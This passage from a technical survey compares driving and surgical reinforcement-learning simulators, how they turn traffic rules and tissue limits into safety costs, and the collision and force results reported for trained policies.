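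Another remedy is to keep the replay and count only the collisions that the policy's car causes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), one policy collided in 1.6% of replayed scenes but was at fault in only 0.6%, so a cost for every contact would mostly penalize collisions the policy did not cause. Deciding who is at fault requires a separate rule, and the researchers describe how to test collision avoidance fairly as an open question.

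Errors in the recordings also add false collisions. When Fu and colleagues moved the car that the policy normally controls along the path its human driver took, with reactive traffic around it, Waymax reported a collision in 0.61% of episodes and a departure from the road in 0.32%. They attribute this to noise in the recorded positions and vehicle outlines. The recorded human driving would therefore fail a cost limit that allows a collision in only 0.1% of episodes.

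### Data, speed and safety signals

nuPlan, an open tool that Motional released in 2021, has recordings from four cities and can either replay the traffic or make it react. ScenarioNet, MetaDrive's open companion tool, accepts recordings from both Waymo and nuPlan. PufferDrive, also open, is a faster successor to GPUDrive. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues announced PufferDrive's current major version in *PufferDrive 2.0* in December 2025.

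| Tool | Recorded data and limits on use | Reported speed | Safety events | Built-in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonRoad-RL | Over 4,000 open scenes, some of them simulated; converters for drone datasets released for scientific use | About 500 training steps per second on 32 processor threads | Collision, leaving the road, unsafe following distance | None |
| Waymax | Waymo clips, non-commercial use only | Over 5,000 scene steps per second in batches of 16 | Collision, leaving the road or route, impossible movements | None |
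| GPUDrive | Waymo clips, non-commercial use only | Over 1 million agent steps per second | Collision, touching a road edge | None |
| PufferDrive 2.0 | Waymo clips, non-commercial use only; also CARLA maps | About 300,000 training steps per second | Collision, leaving the road | None |
| nuPlan | Own recordings, non-commercial use only | No graphics-processor acceleration | At-fault collision, leaving the road, wrong direction, speeding, time to collision | None |
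| ScenarioNet with MetaDrive | Several datasets, each under its owner's terms | Depends on MetaDrive | Collision, leaving the road | Yes, from MetaDrive |

The speeds are not directly comparable because an agent step moves one road user, while a scene step in Waymax can move up to 128. Training is also slower than simulation alone. The PufferDrive team reports that GPUDrive's million steps per second fall to between 30,000 and 50,000 in training. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) measured 22,000 for GPUDrive and 745,000 for PufferDrive on a server-grade graphics card in *TerraZero*. They work for Applied Intuition and were presenting a competing simulator, which reached 1.3 million in the same comparison.

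Speed matters because these methods need billions of steps. Training on 10,000 Waymo scenes took about 24 hours with GPUDrive and takes about 15 minutes with PufferDrive, but PufferDrive simulates a simpler world. When its version 2.0 was released, traffic lights and rewards for obeying the law were still only planned.

Of these tools, only ScenarioNet gives users a built-in cost, because its scenes run in MetaDrive. Waymax, like SMARTS, computes collisions and road departures at each step, so users would need to write only a short cost function. CommonRoad-RL also has a separate yes-or-no signal for each event, but uses it to end the episode or change the reward. nuPlan combines its measures into a score for the whole run, and an at-fault collision with another road user reduces that score to zero. Like CARLA's driving score, it is computed after the run ends, so it can't serve as a cost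 at each step.

### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

German traffic law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop behind the car ahead even if it brakes suddenly. A program cannot check "enough distance" until somebody defines it. The usual definition compares the two stopping distances:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=v\,\delta+\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}}.$$

Here v and v_lead are the speeds of the car and the one ahead, a and a_lead are the rates at which they can brake, and δ is the reaction time. Take a car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, with both able to brake at 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds:

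- The car covers 30 × 0.3 = 9 metres before it starts to brake.
- It covers another 30² ÷ 16 = 56.25 metres while braking.
- The car ahead needs 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres to stop.

The safe distance is 9 + 56.25 − 25 = 40.25 metres. It rises to 61.25 metres with a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human's, and to 59 metres if the reaction time stays at 0.3 seconds but the rear car can brake at only 6 m/s².

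Unlike the safe distance, time to collision depends only on the gap between the cars and their closing speed. At a gap of 40.25 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, it is about 4 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not shrinking, but the rear car is breaking the rule because the safe distance is 9 metres.

The next step is to state when the rule applies. Researchers often use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In the version that Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use, G means "at every step" and F means "at some step". A simple form of the distance rule is

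$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{same lane and behind}\;\rightarrow\;\text{gap}>d_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

A practical version also needs an exception for when a car has just cut in, since the driver behind needs time to restore the gap.

A formula of this kind is either satisfied or violated, and each step in violation can be given a cost of 1. Signal temporal logic also measures by how much a rule is satisfied or violated. In the example, a gap of 35 metres gives a margin of 35 − 40.25 = −5.25 metres. A designer could use the shortfall of 5.25 as the cost, which would distinguish a slightly short gap from dangerous tailgating. The rule also fits the state-wise form described earlier, h(x_t) ≤ 0, with h equal to the safe distance minus the gap.

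CommonRoad-RL puts the safe distance into an optional reward penalty instead. When the gap is too short, the reward includes the term

$$r=-\exp\!\Big(c\,\frac{d_{\text{lead}}}{d_{\text{safe}}}\Big),$$

where d_lead is the actual gap. Wang and colleagues intend it to punish cars severely for driving too close. But their settings list a safe-distance coefficient of 5, and if that is c, the printed formula does the opposite. For a safe distance of 40.25 metres, the penalty would be 127 at a gap of 39 metres and only 1.6 at 4 metres. The sign may differ in the code, so users should check it. Policies trained with the detailed reward that contains this term reached their goals less often and crashed more than policies trained with a simple one, which the team attributes to untuned coefficients.

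Many traffic rules are harder to formalise than the one on following distance. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reviewed earlier attempts and found no comprehensive formal set. Munich researchers have since published formulas for motorway and intersection rules, but even a simple-looking rule can have a loophole.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a modified PufferDrive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for touching the stop line while the light was red. The line crossed only the lane entering the junction. When they tested a policy in CARLA and reviewed 110 red-light violations, they found that in about 16% of them the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others occurred because CARLA defines a violation differently. The car had crossed the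 line before the light turned red, which training allowed, but had not yet fully entered the junction, which CARLA counts as a violation.

### Filtering actions with reachability analysis

A safety filter can use reachability analysis to calculate every position a car could occupy over a short period, given its possible actions and bounded errors in its motion. The filter also calculates every position other road users could reach. If the two regions never overlap at the same moment, the action is safe for that period.

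*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) applies such a filter to 2,000 CommonRoad scenes. The researchers trained a policy without the filter, then added the filter for testing. It looks 0.8 seconds ahead and changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. It accounts for everything the other cars could do within the traffic rules, not just their most likely path.

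| | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) |
| Policy with filter | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) |

The filter removed all the collisions without making the car too cautious to reach its goals. Each correction took 0.043 seconds on average, and the car replanned every 0.4 seconds. The unfiltered policy was already fairly safe, though, so the test does not show how well the filter would work with an unsafe policy. Zero collisions in 2,000 scenes is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15%.

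The mathematical guarantee covers only the 0.8 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 24 metres in that time but needs 56.25 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so it could be safe throughout that time and still be unable to avoid a crash afterwards. The researchers suggest adding a backup planner that always has a safe manoeuvre ready. The guarantee also fails if another driver breaks a rule that the prediction assumes everyone follows.

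SanDRA, by Lin and colleagues, combines reachability analysis with formal traffic rules. A large language model ranks possible manoeuvres, such as braking in the current lane, and a filter picks the first one that passes its checks. The filter calculates which states the car could reach during a manoeuvre without colliding or breaking a rule, and rejects the manoeuvre if there are none. The calculation slightly overestimates the reachable region, so an empty result proves that the manoeuvre can't meet those conditions, but a non-empty one doesn't prove that a safe path exists. A later planning step still has to find one.

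Some of the clearest evidence for enforcing rules during training comes from ships. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) restricted a policy to actions that satisfied formal collision-avoidance rules. The policy never collided in simulated encounters, during or after training. Policies that had information about the rules but could break them often collided even after training. Ships have more room and time to manoeuvre than cars, so the result may not carry over to a busy road.

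### Policies trained on billions of steps

The lowest collision rates for policies trained at scale come from self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in a scene, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network this way in GPUDrive. After a day of training on one graphics card, its cars reached their goals 99.8% of the time in 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes.

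In 2026, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained policies in PufferDrive for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. Some policies learned only from self-play. For others, the researchers trained a second network to copy a small set of human recordings and penalised the policy for departing too far from that network's behaviour. The table also includes SMART, a model that learned from 52 days of human driving without self-play.

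| Policy | Other road users in the test | Collisions | At-fault collisions | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive self-play, 2025 | Copies of the policy | 0.44% | Not reported | 0.31% |
| PufferDrive self-play, 2026 | Copies of the policy | 1.0% | Not reported | 0.2% |
| PufferDrive self-play, 2026 | Replayed | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play plus 3 hours of human data, 2026 | Copies of the policy | 0.2% | Not reported | 0.6% |
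| Self-play plus 3 hours of human data, 2026 | Replayed | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| SMART, 2026 test | Replayed | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

A little human data reduced at-fault collisions by about 70% when self-play policies drove among recorded humans, but the car left the road twice as often. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without human data. In the 200 most difficult scenes, policies with human data still had an at-fault collision rate of 2.1% to 2.8%.

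None of these self-play policies trained under a cost limit or used a safety filter. Their rewards instead included a penalty for colliding or leaving the road, which was 0.75 in the 2025 experiment and 1 in the 2026 one. Reaching the goal earned 1 in both. In the 2025 experiment, a car that hit something once and still reached the goal therefore earned 0.25, while a car that waited safely until time ran out earned 0. With the 2026 penalty, both cars would earn 0. TerraZero also penalizes collisions, as well as traffic-rule violations, and can stop or remove a car that breaks a rule.

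Sisask and colleagues followed a similar approach but did less well when they tested their policies in Waymax with reactive traffic. The better of their two policies collided in 2.20% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with a network about ten times larger. Some of these collisions were unavoidable. In 20% of the 56 failures they examined, which included road departures, another vehicle had suddenly appeared in front of the policy's car or inside it.

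These rates are still high compared with real driving. An at-fault collision in 0.6% of nine-second scenes equals one every 25 minutes, or every 17 kilometres at an average of 40 km/h. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The comparison is rough because the simulator counts even the lightest contact and Waymo's clips come from dense traffic.

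A policy that rarely collides can still break traffic law. In 63 tests where a car on a side road met one on a main road, Sisask and colleagues' policy had no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. Hiding the side road's yield line changed the outcome in only one test. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped 39% of the time. The reward had no term for yielding at yield lines or crossings, and the researchers had not found a general way to compute whether a car had yielded at a line.

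## Open surgical simulators and the physical limits they model

Surgeons have to touch, pull and cut tissue, so a surgical simulator can't treat every contact as a violation, the way a driving simulator can when the policy's car touches another object. Whether a contact does harm depends on what the instrument touches, how hard it presses and whether it is cutting, so a useful cost function needs more physics than a check for overlapping outlines.

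Most open surgical simulators model laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, in which long, thin instruments and a camera enter the abdomen through small incisions. Several things can go wrong physically:

- An instrument can pull or press hard enough to tear tissue.
- It can touch or cut the wrong structure. In gallbladder removal, as Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues (2023), in *LapGym*, point out, a damaged gallbladder leaks bile into the abdomen, and a damaged liver bleeds and obscures the view.
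- Its tip can leave the region where the robot is supposed to work, or a joint can reach the end of its range.
- Its shaft can push sideways against the incision and strain the abdominal wall.

### The remote centre of motion

A laparoscopic instrument passes through a trocar, a short tube that sits in the incision. To avoid dragging the abdominal wall sideways, the instrument must pivot about the point where it crosses the wall, called the remote centre of motion (RCM). It is "remote" because the robot has no joint there, so the arm outside the body must move in a way that keeps the shaft passing through that point.

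A free object can move in six ways, along three axes and around each of them. The remote center of motion (RCM) limits an instrument's shaft to four: tilting, panning, spinning about its own axis, and sliding in or out. Because the shaft pivots at the RCM, the outer end must move right for the tip to move left.

A simulator can measure strain on the incision as the shortest distance between the RCM and the axis of the shaft. If c is the RCM, p any point on the axis and u a vector of length 1 along it, the deviation is

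$$e=\big\lVert (c-p)-\big((c-p)\cdot u\big)\,u \big\rVert .$$

If the robot tilts the shaft about c, e stays at zero, but if it shifts the shaft 4 mm sideways without tilting it, e is 4 mm.

How much deviation is harmless depends on the fit between the shaft and the port. Oh, Yee and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints*, simulated two robot arms operating on an appendix with 5 mm shafts in 6 mm ports. A shaft at right angles to the port has 0.5 mm of clearance on each side. Tilting it by an angle θ stretches its outline in the plane of the port to 5/cos θ, which leaves a clearance of

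$$\tfrac12\Big(6-\frac{5}{\cos\theta}\Big)\ \text{mm}.$$

This gives a clearance of 0.37 mm at 18.3°, the starting tilt of one arm, and zero at about 34°. Oh and colleagues score every episode against a fixed threshold of 3 mm, roughly eight times the starting clearance. In one scripted run, the deviation rose to 2.6 mm when the grasper took the weight of the tissue. That is within the threshold, although the shaft must already have been pressing on the edge of the port. Learned controllers mostly did better. In 84 episodes where they grasped the appendix, the median peak deviation was 0.12 mm, and 79 episodes stayed within 3 mm.

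Many surgical simulators don't need to measure this deviation. Most instruments in LapGym accept commands only for the four permitted movements, and SurRoL, another platform, models its robot arms from the RCM outwards. The shaft therefore passes through the fixed point whatever the policy does. This assumption is reasonable for da Vinci robots, whose arms hold the point mechanically. A general-purpose arm, like the ones Oh and colleagues used, can pull its instrument off the point, so a policy for such an arm needs a constraint on e.

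### Platforms with rigid objects

Several platforms simulate the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a robot built from da Vinci hardware and used in many research laboratories. Richter, Orosco and Yip (2019), in *Open-Sourced Reinforcement Learning Environments for Surgical Robotics*, introduced dVRL as the first open reinforcement learning environment for surgical robots. It has two tasks: moving an instrument's tip to a target, and carrying a small cylinder to a target. The reward at each step is 0 if the tip or cylinder is within 3 mm of the target and −1 otherwise. Every episode lasts 100 steps.

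dVRL confines the tip to a cube, 10 cm wide for reaching and 5 cm wide for carrying. The only obstacle is a table, and the reward has no term for hitting it. Each action can move the tip by at most 1 mm along each axis, because Richter and colleagues found that larger steps made the joints of a real dVRK overshoot. This protects the hardware without any cost function, but it doesn't stop the policy from steering the instrument slowly into something.

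*SurRoL* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the range to ten tasks. Six use one or two instrument arms, for example to pick up a needle, retrieve gauze or move a block between pegs, and four use the camera arm. In nine of the ten, the reward depends only on reaching the goal. In the peg task, the policy has to steer a block around obstacles, but a collision lowers the reward only if it delays or prevents success.

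SurRoL also has more realistic grasping. In dVRL, a closing gripper picks up any object that its proximity sensor detects, whereas SurRoL requires the jaws to hold the object by friction. Xu and colleagues compared needle-picking policies trained with friction-based grasping against policies trained with a simpler rule that attaches the needle at a distance of 2 mm.

| Training rule | Success with attachment | Success with friction |
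|---|---|---|
| Attachment within 2 mm | 76.5% | 34.2% |
| Friction | 70.7% | 81.3% |

Policies trained in a simulator that attaches the needle to the instrument without requiring contact often closed the jaws near the needle without touching it. Such a simulator also can't provide a realistic contact force for a cost function.

AMBF-RL (2022) has one task, in which a dVRK arm reaches for a point. Its underlying simulator can model deformable objects in principle, but Scheikl and colleagues found none more complex than suture thread in the available scenes. Surgical Gym (2023) has five reaching and camera-control tasks and runs them on a graphics processor for speed. It has no soft tissue either, so these four platforms can test whether a policy reaches the right place but not whether it would injure an organ on the way.

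### Soft tissue, thread and blood

UnityFlexML (2020) was the first of these platforms to include soft tissue. Its task is tissue retraction, which means lifting tissue to expose what lies underneath. The platform depends on Flex, a physics engine that Nvidia has discontinued.

LapGym has the widest range of soft-tissue tasks, with 12 environments for navigation, dissection, and handling soft objects and thread. In one, a policy must cut the connective tissue under a flap without damaging the flap. In another, it must tighten a loop of thread around a soft tube.

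LapGym simulates physics with SOFA, an open medical simulator that uses the finite element method. SOFA divides an organ into many small elements, calculates how much each one is stretched or squashed, and uses the material's stiffness to work out the internal forces. To simulate cutting, it removes the elements that a cutting instrument touches.

This method is slow. When Scheikl and colleagues trained PPO on the thread-loop task, eight parallel copies produced fewer than a million steps in 48 hours, or fewer than six per second. The tasks are also hard to learn. A policy given exact coordinates completed a three-stage gallbladder task in about 40% of episodes, and one given camera images never learned the full task.

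Position-based dynamics is faster. It represents tissue as particles joined by rules, such as a rule that two neighbours should stay 10 mm apart. If two particles of equal mass drift 12 mm apart, the solver moves each one back 1 mm without calculating the force that real tissue would exert. In the basic method, the tissue's apparent stiffness depends on the length of the time step. An extended version, XPBD, removes this dependence by giving each rule its own softness.

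*CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026), released in August, uses both versions on a graphics processor. Its three surgical tasks are lifting tissue, sucking up blood and moving an ultrasound probe over soft tissue. On one graphics card, it reached 2.03 million steps per second for a simple cart-and-pole task but only 8,860 for pushing a soft body. Ou and colleagues present the tasks as demonstrations of the software and its speed, and don't report how well the trained policies performed. They also warn that contacts between rigid objects are less accurate than in engines such as MuJoCo. FF-SRL (2024) also runs surgical simulation on a graphics processor.

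Some of the same researchers chose a different method for suturing. In *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method*, Mussin, Ou and Tavakoli (2026) kept position-based dynamics for the thread but used the material point method for the tissue. They considered position-based dynamics too unphysical for tissue because its parameters don't correspond to measurable properties. In the material point method, moving points carry the tissue's mass, velocity and stress, and the simulation calculates how they affect one another on a fixed grid.

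In this task, the policy pushes a needle into tissue at one marker and out at another. The needle entered within one marker diameter of the entry marker in 80% of test episodes and exited within the same distance of the exit marker in 68%. It moves in a single plane without a robot arm, so the task does not model the remote center of motion (RCM) or arm-organ collisions.

### Photorealistic scenes

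ORBIT-Surgical (2024) uses Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robotics simulator, to render realistic images. Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, list needle extraction, handover and tissue manipulation among its tasks, and note that it can run many copies of a simulation at once. Realistic images matter for safety when a policy relies on a camera, because it must recognise an artery to avoid it. LapGym's images are much simpler, as Scheikl and colleagues acknowledge.

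A simulator can render realistic images and still model tissue physics poorly. Gao and colleagues say Isaac Sim supports deformable objects and fluids, but Ou and colleagues describe the soft-body support in PhysX, Isaac Sim's main physics engine, as limited.

The table summarises the platforms. "Not established" means a user would have to check the platform itself. The reported speeds come from different tasks and computers, so they are not directly comparable.

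| Platform | Tasks | Physics | Reported speed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dVRL | Reach, pick and carry | V-REP, rigid | 48 steps per second, or 245 with eight copies | Public code |
| SurRoL | Ten needle, gauze, peg and camera tasks | PyBullet, rigid | About 150 Hz | Public code, MIT licence |
| AMBF-RL | Reach | AMBF, based on Bullet | Not established | Needs Ubuntu 18.04 and an old release of the Robot Operating System |
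| Surgical Gym | Five reaching and camera tasks | Isaac Sim, rigid | Not established | Public code |
| UnityFlexML | Tissue retraction | Nvidia Flex, deformable | Not established | Physics engine discontinued |
| LapGym | 12 laparoscopic tasks | SOFA, finite elements | Under 6 steps per second in the slowest task | Public code, MIT licence |
| FF-SRL | Not established | Runs on a graphics processor | Not established | Not established |
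| CRESSim-Neo | Retraction, suction, ultrasound | Position-based dynamics | 8,860 steps per second for pushing a soft body | Public code |
| Suturing simulator | Needle insertion, driving and extraction | Position-based thread, material-point tissue | About 6 ms of computing per 4 ms of simulated time, for ten copies | No code link in the paper |
| ORBIT-Surgical | Needle and tissue tasks | Isaac Sim | Not established | Described as open |

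Public code may still be hard to run. Xu and colleagues built SurRoL for Python 3.7 and TensorFlow 1.14, both long out of date. LapGym's code page, *sofa_env*, listed several Linux versions and Windows Subsystem for Linux as tested in mid-2024, but a build problem kept the code from working on macOS.

### Which violations the platforms record

The next table is based on the platforms' papers, so their current code may differ. It includes the appendix simulator that Oh and colleagues built to screen finished policies. Their paper doesn't link to the simulator's code.

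| Platform | Violations measured | Effect on reward or episode | Separate built-in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| dVRL | None described; the workspace is a fixed boundary | None | None described |
| SurRoL | None described, although the engine simulates contacts | None | None described |
| LapGym | Contacts and workspace limits in many tasks; force in the gallbladder task | Penalties, some with a default weight of zero; only the rope-cutting task can end in failure | None described |
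| CRESSim-Neo | None described for the surgical tasks | Users write the reward and the conditions for ending an episode | None described |
| Suturing simulator | Sideways or lengthwise sliding of the needle inside tissue | Penalty | None described |
| Appendix simulator | RCM deviation and peak force | Reported for each episode | None described |
| AMBF-RL, Surgical Gym, UnityFlexML, FF-SRL, ORBIT-Surgical | Not established | Not established | Not established |

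None of the six platforms with known entries has a documented counterpart to MetaDrive's cost, so users have to write their own.

This would be fairly easy on some platforms because the physics engine already calculates the necessary quantities. The suturing simulator computes the impulse that tissue exerts on each piece of thread. Dividing the impulse by the time step gives an average force, but the published reward doesn't use it. CRESSim-Neo lets users run their own calculations on particle positions at each step, which could include a check for contact with a forbidden structure.

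LapGym comes closest to having a built-in cost because its developers included safety terms in the reward, but the default weights on these terms are often low. In the flap task, cutting connective tissue adds 0.5 to the reward and cutting the flap subtracts 0.1. If both terms count the elements removed, a cut through one element of connective tissue and four of the flap still yields a net reward of 0.1.

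Scheikl and colleagues warn that larger penalties can hinder exploration, especially if safe and unsafe states look alike, as they do when scissors are slightly off the cutting line. One solution is to start with small penalties and increase them during training.

LapGym also reports that learning failed more often when episodes ended after a violation. It suggests the policy may have had an incentive to end episodes early to avoid further negative rewards, as a simulated car can by crashing. In every LapGym task except rope cutting, an episode therefore ends early only if the policy succeeds. In rope cutting, it also ends, with a penalty of 20, once the policy has cut too many wrong ropes to finish.

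### Separating a cost from a LapGym reward

The gallbladder task, `GraspLiftAndTouchEnv`, shows how a user could turn penalties into a cost. A grasper must take hold of the gallbladder and lift it to expose a marked point. A cautery hook, which cuts with an electric current, must then touch that point and switch on. The reward at each step is a weighted sum,

$$r_t=\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i,$$

where each ψ_i is a measured feature, such as a distance or a yes-or-no signal for contact, and w_i is its weight. The table groups the features and suggests where each belongs.

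| Feature | Default weight | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 200 | Reward |
| Current phase completed | 10 | Reward |
| Gallbladder in the grasper | 20 | Reward |
| New grasp; lost grasp | 10; −10 | Reward |
| Grasper's distance from the gallbladder's end; change in that distance | −0.2; −10 | Reward |
| Grasper pulls the gallbladder back | 0.005 | Reward |
| Hook's distance from the target; change in that distance | −0.5, or −5 in the last phase; −1 | Reward |
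| Change in the hook's activation at the target | 1 | Reward |
| Target visible, number of grasp contacts and three similar features | 0 | Reward, if used |
| Hook touches grasper, gallbladder or liver | −0.1 each | Contact cost |
| Grasper touches liver | −0.1 | Contact cost |
| Gallbladder pushed into liver; change in this | −0.1; −0.01 | Contact cost |
| Force on the gallbladder | −0.003 | Force cost |
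| An action would take either instrument outside its workspace or joint limits (four features) | 0 | Workspace cost |

The default weights make safety a small part of the reward. A policy step lasts 0.1 seconds, so an agent that rests its hook against the liver for five seconds loses 0.1 points on each of 50 steps, or 5 points in total. Finishing the task earns 200 points. Under the published formula, holding the gallbladder earns 20 points per step, four times the penalty for five seconds of liver contact.

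A researcher could define three costs instead:

$$c^{\text{contact}}_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if there is a forbidden contact}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad c^{\text{force}}_t=\max(0,\,F_t-F_{\max}),$$

and a workspace cost of 1 whenever an action would cross a limit. Here F_t is the force on the gallbladder and F_max the largest permitted force. A contact limit of 5 would then allow half a second of forbidden contact per episode, however many points the policy earns for finishing. The force limit suits a state-wise constraint better, since a single hard pull can tear tissue.

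LapGym lets users replace the reward function without rewriting the simulation, so the code for this is short. The researcher sets the weights of the transferred features to zero, to avoid penalising them twice, and returns the costs in `info`. Two details need care:

- The hook has to touch tissue at the marked point to complete the task. A zero limit on all contact between the hook and the gallbladder could therefore rule out success. Contact at the target in the last phase should not count, and contact elsewhere should probably cost more when the hook is switched on.
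- The simulator advances the physics twice for every policy step. A force cost should use the larger of the two forces, or it could miss a short peak.

### Soft-tissue accuracy and force limits

The force cost is only as good as the simulated tissue. For a small stretch, the force in a strip of tissue is approximately

$$F=E\,A\,\frac{\Delta L}{L},$$

where E is the tissue's stiffness (its Young's modulus), A the strip's cross-section and ΔL/L the stretch as a fraction of its length. Take a strip with a cross-section of 1 cm² that an instrument stretches by 10%, and a force limit of 0.5 newtons:

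- At a stiffness of 6 kilopascals (kPa), the force is 0.06 newtons, well within the limit.
- At 30 kPa, it is 0.3 newtons.
- At 192 kPa, it is 1.92 newtons, almost four times the limit.

The instrument makes the same movement each time, so whether the policy stays within the force limit depends entirely on the tissue stiffness that the simulator's developer chose. If the simulated tissue is too soft, a policy can stay within the limit in training but pull too hard on a patient. If it is too stiff, the policy may learn not to lift the tissue at all.

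Tissue stiffness can't be determined just by watching the tissue move. Oh and colleagues modeled a rabbit's organs in a simulator from a video with depth measurements and took their stiffness from the literature, using 12 kPa for the appendix. They then simulated a surgeon's lifts and compared the movement of points on the appendix with the recording. The typical error was 11.8 mm. Increasing the stiffness 32-fold, from 6 to 192 kPa, only reduced the error from 12.3 to 11.6 mm. Choosing between these values would require force measurements, which the recording didn't include.

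An error of 11.8 mm also matters for contact costs. It is only slightly smaller than the 14.2 mm error from assuming the appendix doesn't move at all. While an instrument lifts an organ, the simulator may therefore place nearby tissue about a centimetre from its true position and record contacts that would not happen, or miss ones that would.

The numerical method can change the stiffness as well. One of the two physics engines that Oh and colleagues used divides organs into blocks. Its automatic setting gave the appendix so few blocks that it couldn't bend over the grasper's jaws, however soft the specified material was. Soft tissue can also make the simulation unstable. When the grasper lifted the appendix by 30 mm, the simulation broke down in all three trials at 3 kPa and again at 6 kPa, but in none at 48 kPa. A developer who stiffens tissue to keep the simulation running also raises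 every force that the cost function receives.

Grasping is especially difficult to simulate. With friction alone, the simulated jaws failed to hold the appendix in all 15 trials, so Oh and colleagues fixed part of the tissue to the jaws whenever they closed on it. The grasp then held in 13 of 15 trials, but this method leaves out slipping, tearing and the pressure of the jaws. During a grasp, the reported force is the one that keeps the tissue fixed to the instrument, not the one real tissue would exert, so a limit on it would be unreliable while the robot is pulling.

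An earlier version of this attachment caused false violations. It attached the tissue at its original resting position, so tissue that had already moved jumped by up to 17.8 mm in a single step. In the version with full robot arms, the jolt pushed the RCM deviation to 16.4 mm. A cost function would have penalized the policy for severe strain on the incision that a software fault caused, much as a driving policy can be penalized when replayed traffic hits its car from behind. Attaching the tissue at its current position removed the jumps.

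The suturing simulator has a more basic problem with units. If its two published stiffness constants are in pascals, they correspond to a Young's modulus of 500 kPa, compared with 5 to 30 kPa for the abdominal organs that Oh and colleagues modelled. At the nominal scale, the tissue block is two metres wide. Mussin and colleagues say that users can rescale the simulation to match real measurements. Without this rescaling, a force limit in newtons would have no clinical meaning in the simulator.

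A researcher without force measurements can test how much a result depends on the assumed stiffness. Force rises with stiffness for the same movement, so a policy that stays within the force limit at the stiffest plausible value has a safety margin if the real tissue is softer. Force limits alone don't protect very soft tissue, because an instrument can overstretch it with little force. A limit on stretch would protect it and depends less directly on stiffness, but the simulator must accurately model where the tissue deforms. In the appendix simulator, the stretch was more concentrated around the grasper than in the real organ, so a stretch limit could be too strict near the jaws and too lenient further away.

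## Spinal drilling: SafeRPlan and SonoGym

Bone hardly deforms, so a safety cost for drilling can depend on the drill's position instead of on tissue forces, which simulators often get wrong. Researchers at Balgrist University Hospital and ETH Zurich built two simulated drilling tasks with such a cost. SafeRPlan came first, and SonoGym added ultrasound images and public code.

### Pedicle screws and the room for error

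Spinal fusion immobilises part of the spine with screws joined by metal rods, as *Automated multi-objective pedicle screw planning* describes. Each screw passes through a pedicle, one of two short bridges of bone connecting the thick front part of a vertebra to the arch behind it. The spinal canal lies between the two pedicles. A screw that breaks through the pedicle's inner wall (a medial breach) can injure the spinal cord or a nerve root, and one that goes too deep can come out of the front of the vertebra, near large blood vessels.

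In SafeRPlan's simulations, the screw's diameter is usually 70% of the pedicle's width, so a pedicle 10 mm wide would take a 7 mm screw and leave 1.5 mm on each side. A screw that starts in the centre but is tilted by just over 4° uses up that margin within 20 mm.

*Ex vivo breach detection using electrical conductivity during robotic pedicle drilling* (2026) identifies pedicle preparation as the riskiest phase and notes that deformities such as scoliosis make the entry point especially hard to find. Robots have not removed the danger, and Vitale, a spine surgeon quoted in NewYork-Presbyterian's *Neurology, Orthopedics, and Pediatric Orthopedics*, describes the safety problems reported with robotic spine surgery as "largely neurological".

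Surgeons grade screw placement on the Gertzbein-Robbins scale. Grade A means the screw lies entirely inside the pedicle, grade B that it protrudes by up to 2 mm, and each further grade down to E adds about 2 mm. *The safety and accuracy of radiation free spinal navigation* reports results for existing navigation in cadavers, where 106 of 137 screw positions were grade A and the other 31 were grade B. The average distance from the planned position was 2.3 to 2.4 mm.

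Navigation systems of this kind usually need a CT scan before the operation and a surgeon to plan each screw by hand, and they may also need X-rays during the operation. The software then has to match the plan to the patient on the table. *All-Ultrasound-Guided Path Planning for Robotic Pedicle Screw Placement* calls the procedure lengthy. Ultrasound involves no radiation and can track the spine as it moves, but it shows mainly the rear surface of the bone, so a policy that relies on it has to infer the rest of the bone.

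### SafeRPlan's drilling task

In *Safe Deep RL for Intraoperative Planning of Pedicle Screw Placement*, Ao, Esfandiari and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to choose the drill's path during the operation. They later called the method SafeRPlan. The observation is a coarse 3D grid of 5 mm cells that contains the drill and the rear surface of the vertebra, as software might reconstruct it from ultrasound. The surface points have random errors of a few millimetres.

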